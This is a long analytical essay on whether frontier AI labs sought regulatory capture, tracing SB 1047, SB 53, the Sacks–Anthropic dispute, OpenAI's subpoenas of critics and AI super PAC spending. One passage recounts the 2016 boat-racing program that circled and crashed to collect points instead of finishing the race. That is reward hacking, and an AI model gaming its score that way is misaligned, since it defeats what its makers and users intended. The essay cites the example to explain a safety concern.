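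People who still believe the charge can reply that the labs wanted a different law, since a federal license would shut out rivals across the country, while a California audit requirement would mostly create paperwork and lawsuits. OpenAI did write that it supported federal regulation. But the three federal bills it endorsed in its letter would have given the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. None would have made OpenAI test a model or submit to an audit, and the letter doesn't mention licensing. Wiener had already told start-up founders that he had no confidence in Congress to act, and Anthropic made the same prediction to Newsom. If a company accepts rules only from Congress while Congress is passing none, it is in practice choosing to have no rules. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill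 will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener says that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill."

The reply is stronger as a point about the bill itself. SB 1047 required no license and exempted nearly all small companies, so it offered the labs little protection in return for the burdens it imposed. Their opposition to it doesn't show whether they would have opposed a law that protected them more.

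Meta had a separate reason to object because it published open models. The bill required the original developer's safety protocol to account for other people modifying a model, which may take very little effort. The Assembly committee's analysis cites OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). Leaked figures suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after someone else had added as much as a third of the original amount of training.

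Developers with much less money than Meta shared this worry. Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face compared the demand for a guarantee to making the developer of a word processor promise that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla warned that the bill would leave AI more concentrated in a few large companies. The final version required reasonable care, which is much less than a guarantee, but open developers might still have found it harder to show than closed ones.

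The bill's extra burden on open developers is the best remaining support for the capture charge. But it also makes OpenAI's and Google's opposition harder to explain, because they would have gained from a rule that held back Meta.

A third defense is that a rule can favor companies that dislike it if it costs their challengers more, as the owl rules did in Yandle's timber case. This is sound economics, but it is a large concession, because anyone who relies on it no longer claims that the labs lobbied for the rule.

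Whether the charge of regulatory capture applies to SB 1047 depends on which challengers the bill would have covered. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups, including several it had funded, had raised more than that. But the bill would have applied only to start-ups that spent that much on computing for a single model. Li's company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), and would have had to spend 43% of it on one training run to be covered. The bill would therefore have affected only the few start-ups rich enough to compete directly with OpenAI. Those start-ups matter most for competition at the frontier, so the objection has some merit, but a company that can spend $100 million on one model can usually afford to hire an auditor.

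The positions were nearly the reverse of what the regulatory capture theory predicts. Google and OpenAI, both established companies, opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, a lab founded in 2023, supported it. Musk had other reasons for his position, including a long-standing fear of AI and a feud with Sam Altman, so his support alone is weak evidence against the theory.

Share prices offer a rough check on the bill's expected effects. Astral Codex Ten noted that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5% on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before, so the veto should have removed from share prices about a third of any damage or protection that investors expected from the bill. Neither effect was visible. But these companies are enormous, and if the bill had been expected to raise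 or lower Alphabet's value by 0.3%, the veto would have moved its share price by only 0.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Its supporters suspected that the industry had swayed him, which would make the veto a case of regulatory capture through weak rules. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill, named the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced a group of experts to develop better rules. Its best-known member was Li, whose company was backed by Andreessen Horowitz. These connections show that opponents had access to the governor, but not that they changed his mind. He had been warning publicly against over-regulation since May.

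Newsom (2024) gave the legislature three main reasons for vetoing the bill. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also wanted rules to be based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

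Newsom did not mention regulatory capture, and his first reason for the veto, that the bill left out smaller models, runs counter to that charge. The bill left them out so that small companies would not have to bear its costs, and a law that included them would have been much closer to the barrier that Andreessen Horowitz had warned about. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really held this objection, but acknowledged that Newsom might have meant that the state should regulate uses of AI instead of models, as Ng and LeCun had argued.

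Newsom also rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress failed to act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public.

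## The White House against Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

A year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed a milder AI safety law that Anthropic had supported. Two weeks later David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Andreessen and Ng had accused the industry in general terms, but Sacks named a company, and his accusation could be checked against the new law.

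### The exchange of October 2025

Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy work. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a conference talk he published on October 13, Clark (2025) compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds they are clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark argued, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." He said he was "deeply afraid."

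Clark explained his fear by pointing out that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of recognizing that it was an AI system, and that AI tools were already writing some of the code for their successors. He also recalled a boat-racing game that he and Dario Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. Their program learned to circle endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. Clark still thought it showed the basic problem, that a system may pursue its score instead of the result its makers wanted. He was making this argument in public about four years before Anthropic existed, which is decent evidence that he believes it.

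The essay doesn't name a bill or ask for a license. Clark urged the public to force AI companies to publish data about jobs, mental health and misbehaving models, which would bind Anthropic too. One passage does support Sacks's charge. In it Clark, who is in charge of Anthropic's lobbying, openly described how fear leads to law. He wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that some crisis would surely come. But Clark could expect an alarm to change policy without raising a false one.

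Sacks also accused Anthropic of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. A week later, Amodei published a longer answer, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) presents it as a response to Sacks. Much of the statement is about loyalty rather than capture. Amodei mentioned a $200 million defense contract and his praise for Trump's AI plan, and denied that Anthropic's models were unusually politically biased.

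Amodei answered the accusation by saying that the California law exempted smaller companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also said that hurting start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is the better argument. The point about customers is weak, as it was for OpenAI in 2023, because it does not apply to start-ups that train rivals to Claude, Anthropic's model.

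Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a prominent Democratic donor, also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), which probably did little to win over the White House. In December 2025 Amodei went to Washington to repair relations (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*), but they got worse. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though that dispute was about the limits Anthropic set on military use.

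### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

The law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after the veto, drawing on a report by the expert group Newsom had convened. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which uses both compute and revenue thresholds.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and does not plan to | None |
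| Above 10^26 operations, with revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| Above 10^26 operations, with revenue of more than $500 million | All of the above. Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, summarize risk assessments for each new model, and send the state regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company |

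For the middle group, the basic facts are a website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports and what it is for. The law doesn't set a safety standard for the largest companies. They decide which risks to measure and what level of danger is too high, and they have to do what they said they would. No agency can refuse them permission to release a model.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the bill a "very light-touch approach." The bill had become lighter over the summer, when legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. *California’s newly signed AI law*, an article whose headline says that Big Tech got exactly what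 it wanted, criticizes the lack of independent verification. The summer's amendments give some support to this charge of capture by weak rules.

The big labs were already doing most of what SB 53 requires. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Labs can use the document they usually publish with a new model as the required report. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold, and about 0.014% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025.

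### Whether SB 53 protects Anthropic

Fortune (2025) lists OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that must comply. Elon Musk's xAI, which had merged with the social network X, probably must too, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies. The heaviest duties therefore fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

Anthropic could still gain if compliance cost its rivals more. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major lab to publish a compliance plan. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic argued that without the law, labs might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A company that spends heavily on safety has an interest in a law that stops competitors from spending less. This is the best argument for Sacks's view, and it draws largely on Anthropic's own reasoning. But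 Sacks was talking about start-ups, and this argument concerns competition with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which can all afford to write a report.

A company trying to keep out new rivals would be unlikely to choose the $500 million revenue threshold, because it means lighter requirements for the start-ups most likely to challenge Anthropic. By the summer of 2025, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both founded by former OpenAI executives, had each raised at least $2 billion while earning little or nothing. If either trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have to publish the basic facts and report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety plan until its revenue passed $500 million.

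The proposal that would have hurt start-ups came from the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, told legislators that the bill should focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with a fairly small staff. Their point about safety was valid, and Newsom's experts had made it too. But dropping the revenue threshold without changing anything else would have given a start-up with no sales the same duties as Google.

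Andreessen Horowitz liked part of how California's AI safety bill treated start-ups but still thought it risked "entrenching the biggest players," according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*. The firm objected that the law regulates how companies develop AI, which might matter if California later lowered the thresholds or added audits. This worry is about a future law, but it has some basis, because Anthropic said when it endorsed the bill that it wanted developers to disclose more and regulators to be able to update the rules.

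### What Anthropic and the other labs did

Sacks was right that Anthropic helped the bill. It proposed the exemption, endorsed the bill on September 8, and "worked with Senator Wiener to help bring industry to the table," as Clark says in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. (Its large political donations came later, in 2026.) But three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and the state Senate had passed a version 37 to 0 before Anthropic endorsed it. Labor unions, children's groups and the University of California also supported the bill.

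Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their views on the bill, and most companies stayed neutral in public, according to Project Liberty (2025). CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, trade groups that count some of these companies as members, urged Newsom to veto it. A company could therefore avoid opposing a popular safety bill while its trade group did so. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step".

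In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already worked with the agency. The proposal would have let OpenAI satisfy California without doing anything new, although the company also wanted small developers exempted.

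Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's expert group, later agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. Sacks didn't have this fact, but critics of Anthropic could add it to his case. People who study capture worry about such moves because an official may go easy on a future employer. But the group's report doesn't look like a favor to Anthropic, because in it the group warned against the company-size thresholds that Anthropic wanted and supported independent evaluation, which the legislature removed.

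### The state "frenzy" and the failed moratorium

State legislators introduced about 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted around 100, according to an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures quoted by PYMNTS. She cited congressional inaction as a key reason. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills likely to affect private companies. It found 210 in 42 states, and 20 of those bills had passed.

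The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the state AI bills is wrong, because hardly any of them resemble its agenda. The most common subject was governments' own use of AI, with 223 bills, according to the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*. Brookings lists others on employment, health care and automated decisions, and Colorado had passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. Even if Anthropic got full credit for SB 53 and a similar bill in New York, it would be responsible for two bills in a thousand.

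Sacks would have had a better case by saying that Anthropic helped keep the states free to legislate. In the spring of 2025, Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax bill. Amodei publicly opposed it, arguing that it blocked the states without offering a federal standard instead. Sacks supported it, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

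Anthropic was a minor member of a very large opposition to the moratorium. Inside Privacy counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents, along with legislators from all 50 states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican concerned for laws protecting children and privacy, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws. The deal fell apart during an all-night session, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell explains her opposition by pointing to state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

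If the public needed the state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, then the moratorium was itself an attempt at regulatory capture through weak rules. Large companies wanted it, and Congress had no federal law ready to replace the state ones. The moratorium failed, but by August OpenAI, Meta and Google were still pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

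### Sacks's investments and ethics terms

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and kept working there while he advised Trump. Gizmodo notes that he could do both because he was a special government employee, and suggests that he was less concerned about his own regulatory capture than about Anthropic's. Special government employees work for the government no more than 130 days a year. They can keep outside jobs, but the criminal law on conflicts of interest still applies to them unless they get a waiver.

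Sacks got two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. He sold or agreed to sell many of his holdings, and White House lawyers judged that his remaining interests were not substantial enough to compromise his work. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict and said he had followed the ethics rules.

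Investors in hundreds of small AI companies would like fewer state laws, whatever they think of Anthropic. Sacks therefore had a motive to support the moratorium, but little motive to attack SB 53 in particular, since few if any of his start-ups would have to comply with it. He also held public office, so unlike Andreessen he could help write policy that suited his portfolio as well as argue for it. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to show that Sacks's investments, or pressure from the industry, had moved policy away from the public interest. A list of his investments doesn't establish that, just as Clark's essay doesn't establish capture by Anthropic.

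### Huang's and LeCun's accusations

In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything said by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Huang said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said so and had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to his own company. Amodei later called Huang's version an outrageous lie. Huang hadn't cited any statement to support it, and California's SB 53 didn't give Anthropic anything close to a monopoly.

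Huang had a separate quarrel with Anthropic, which wanted strict limits on sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia lost a great deal of business because of those limits. They also hold back Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic, so they are a better candidate than SB 53 for regulatory capture through strict rules. But the Biden administration imposed them for national security reasons in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. The quarrel did not stop Nvidia from agreeing in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

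That same month, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

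Some security researchers also found the report thin, because Anthropic had published few technical details that others could check. LeCun's conclusion about open models is harder to support. The hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model, so the most natural lesson was that closed models need watching too. An advocate of restrictions could answer that Anthropic was at least able to notice the hackers and ban them. But Anthropic wasn't asking for a ban on open models, and SB 53 doesn't contain one.

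### Mythos and the charge of marketing by fear

Critics also say that Anthropic publicizes danger to sell its products, since warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. The best test of this charge came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for a general release, and offered it to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Sacks was less hostile than he had been in October. He said people had to take the cyber threat seriously, but added that Anthropic had a history of scare tactics.

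Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for both claims.

The research group combined about fifteen tests of exploits into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. Some skeptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests. Anthropic made one of the tests that contributed most to the jump, but others came from outside the company.

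The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. At 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for that much searching. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools, but Mozilla rated it as highly as elite human researchers.

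Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype." Britain's AI Security Institute also found "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, but Quinn points out that its tests couldn't establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about the model, put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50. Anthropic seems to have been right about exploits, but it claimed more about finding flaws than anyone could confirm. This evidence doesn't suggest that Anthropic invented the danger, though its claims may have helped it sell some subscriptions.

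Even if Anthropic had exaggerated, that would be a different offense from regulatory capture. A company that makes burglar alarms can mislead its customers by exaggerating the number of break-ins, without involving any legislature. If it reports break-ins accurately but persuades the city to require every house to have a type of alarm that only it is licensed to make, that could be capture. Comparing the warnings with the facts, as Epoch AI did, can show exaggeration, but proving capture requires finding the rule, working out whom it protects and showing that the company got it passed.

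No regulation accompanied the Mythos announcement. Anthropic limited its own sales, which probably cost it money, although the scarcity also brought publicity. Whether the company seeks laws that favor it depends on the terms of SB 53 and of later proposals such as its draft federal bill, and Mythos's capabilities don't affect the merits of those terms. If fear helps sell Claude, Sacks's inference is weaker, because Anthropic would have a commercial reason to warn people even without a regulatory strategy.

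## Subpoenas and election spending, 2025 to 2026

Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to shape state laws. OpenAI suspected that its non-profit critics were working for Elon Musk or Meta, and in 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed the critics' records as part of a lawsuit. That year, OpenAI's president and several investors began funding a campaign against candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. Anthropic then gave $40 million to a group on the other side.

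### What OpenAI demanded

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, later fell out with Altman, and sued to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. The company filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment, which gave it a legal reason to look for evidence that he was behind other attacks on it. By mid-October it had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

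One of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed was the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston. It had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI and had organized an open letter about the restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that OpenAI asked for the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and for all documents about OpenAI's governance, which included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded a question about whether Musk was funding the group. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so any money from Musk would have been a small amount.

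Another was Encode, a group with three full-time staff that had campaigned for SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had earlier worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy brought him a subpoena at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. It listed nine requests, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Most concerned Musk, Meta, the takeover bid or a critical open letter, but three were much broader:

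- documents showing all of Encode's funding sources
- everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance and any change to it
- "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI"

The last request is the hardest to connect with Musk's lawsuit. The legislature was still debating SB 53, and Encode's messages would have shown OpenAI which legislators and former employees had been talking to the bill's supporters. According to Field, OpenAI also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for its documents on SB 1047 and on a bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

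### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and had not fully disclosed who funded it. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI." Kwon called the subpoena routine and said lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate. He also said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53. That is true only in a narrow sense, because the company had asked Newsom to let it satisfy California's requirements through agreements it had already made with others.

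OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary said the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them," according to The Decoder.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and now opposed its restructuring, answered Kwon. He said Encode was not a party to the lawsuit but had filed a friend-of-the-court brief, as non-profits often do, and that the brief contained information about Encode's funding. Three of the other groups, including the Midas Project, had filed no brief. The groups he knew of had all campaigned against the restructuring, and all had also criticized Musk in public.

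Page had a side in the dispute, but the text of the requests supports him. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested, more charitably, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. The requests could well have started that way, but Kwon defended them after people had pointed out how broad they were, so by then the company had endorsed them.

Some of OpenAI's staff disagreed with him. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that he might be risking his career by speaking out, but that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that OpenAI mustn't become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

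### Whether rivals were paying

The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Kwon's posts contained no evidence of a payment from either, and he wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Since some groups refused to hand over records, the lack of evidence doesn't disprove the suspicion, but OpenAI had little to base it on. One clue was that the chair of a subpoenaed group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder, the elderly couple behind the company explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

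Musk gave the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's organization, $10 million for research grants in 2015. He gave OpenAI several times as much in its early years.

In August 2025, a magistrate judge who had earlier let OpenAI investigate Musk's bid ruled that further questions about the bid and Meta's part in it would have to wait, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

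A competitor would have had a reason to pay for the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, since OpenAI would have found it harder to raise money without restructuring. Meta or Musk would have had much less reason to pay for advocacy for SB 53, which regulates their own companies.

The subpoenas burdened even groups that gave OpenAI very little. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Every insurer Johnston approached afterward refused to sell him legal insurance, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

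None of the nine requests to Calvin named Anthropic. But Anthropic, rather than Musk or Meta, became a major open funder of safety advocacy a few months later.

### Two political networks

In August 2025 Silicon Valley investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million in backing and would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the industry. It wanted light regulation and one set of national rules instead of state laws. Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, started months later to counter it.

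| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $12.5 million each | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Money raised by June 30, 2026 | $75.8 million, for the main super PAC alone | $80 million, by its own account |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
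| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Non-profit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

The first total comes from Federal Election Commission filings, which Fearn summarized in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). The second comes from Public First Action's organizers, as reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and outsiders cannot check it in the same way. As of April, Anthropic was the only donor the group had disclosed, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

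OpenAI tried to separate itself from Leading the Future in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, which said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that the head of Build American AI had told the publication in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and had later said that the corporate funders "all have a say." OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI had paid anything, though OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had advised on setting up the network.

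Even if the denials are right, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to a campaign for weaker state rules, which is hard to fit with the theory that frontier labs want strict ones. Many of his colleagues disliked the donation, and seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a super PAC that supports tighter safety rules. In the autumn, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give another $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

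### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores, a former engineer at the data company Palantir, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, so, like SB 53, it mostly does not apply to start-ups.

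By the middle of February 2026, Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million against Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then put its first $450,000 into the race, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the primary on June 23, the two networks had spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Sledge's analysis of federal filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). That was 42% of their primary spending that year. More than $8.1 million of it was spent attacking him. Estimates of spending in his favor vary, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts it at about $15 million.

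Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen as his successor. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led Bores 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

It is unclear what either side's spending achieved. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, but the winner, Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores, who still lost. The attacks also made Bores far better known. In his concession speech, he said that he hadn't entered the race to make a point about AI, but that "some of the most powerful people on the planet" had decided to make an example of him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

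Leading the Future eventually endorsed the RAISE Act. Transformer noted that OpenAI had already made a similar shift and begun to describe the New York and California laws as possible models for a federal one. The endorsement would be odd if the network had spent millions against Bores because his law would crush small companies. A desire to scare other legislators better explains the spending, though the donors may have changed their minds or disagreed with one another.

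### What voters heard

The ads against Bores that reporters quoted were about immigration. They attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency many Manhattan Democrats detest. The narrator of one ad, which Wright described for CNN, said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Bores says he quit Palantir because of its work for ICE. One backer of Leading the Future, the network behind the ads, is Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

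Public First's Democratic arm replied with an ad saying that "right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat," according to NBC News. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm ran an ad praising congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative." The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs in the state were running ads that didn't mention AI, including the one for Gober.

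Voters mostly heard about ICE, Trump and billionaires. None of these ads mentioned regulatory capture, "doomers" or human extinction. Political consultants choose messages likely to move a particular electorate, and hardly any primary voters base their vote on compliance costs for start-ups. The closest thing to a capture charge came from the pro-safety side, in Public First's line about billionaires buying a seat, which was an accusation of capture through weak rules.

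Leading the Future reserved its arguments about regulation for other audiences. Its non-profit, Build American AI, ran issue ads for the industry's legislative agenda, and the two groups spent $10 million campaigning for federal preemption of state AI laws. Transformer also reports that an agency working for the network paid influencers to spread messages hostile to China, and that Build American AI admitted one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. People who saw those posts could not easily tell that the AI industry was paying for them. OpenAI had made much the same complaint about its critics' funding.

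### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress in November. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about AI data centers with helping the party in key races. On election day, voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the whole campaign, but they mostly stayed out of close general-election contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost.

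A super PAC can report an impressive record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for AI super PACs. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. He was probably right about winning elections, but election results don't show whether the spending deters legislators from sponsoring AI bills. A state legislator who saw $8 million of attack ads run against Bores may decide not to sponsor the next RAISE Act, and there would be no record of the missing bill. The vote also didn't test whether the public believes that safety advocates serve the labs, because hardly any candidate raised the question with voters.

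### What Anthropic's money changed

Until 2026, critics who claimed that advocates depended on the labs could point mostly to philanthropists who owned shares in one. That year Anthropic gave directly to Public First Action, with $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The first gift was a quarter of the $80 million that the group said it had raised by the end of June. After the second, Anthropic's share would have been 40% if nobody else had given anything in the meantime. Amodei gave another $1 million himself. An organization that would lose a third or more of its income if one company stopped giving depends on that company in the ordinary sense of the word, which strengthens the critics' case.

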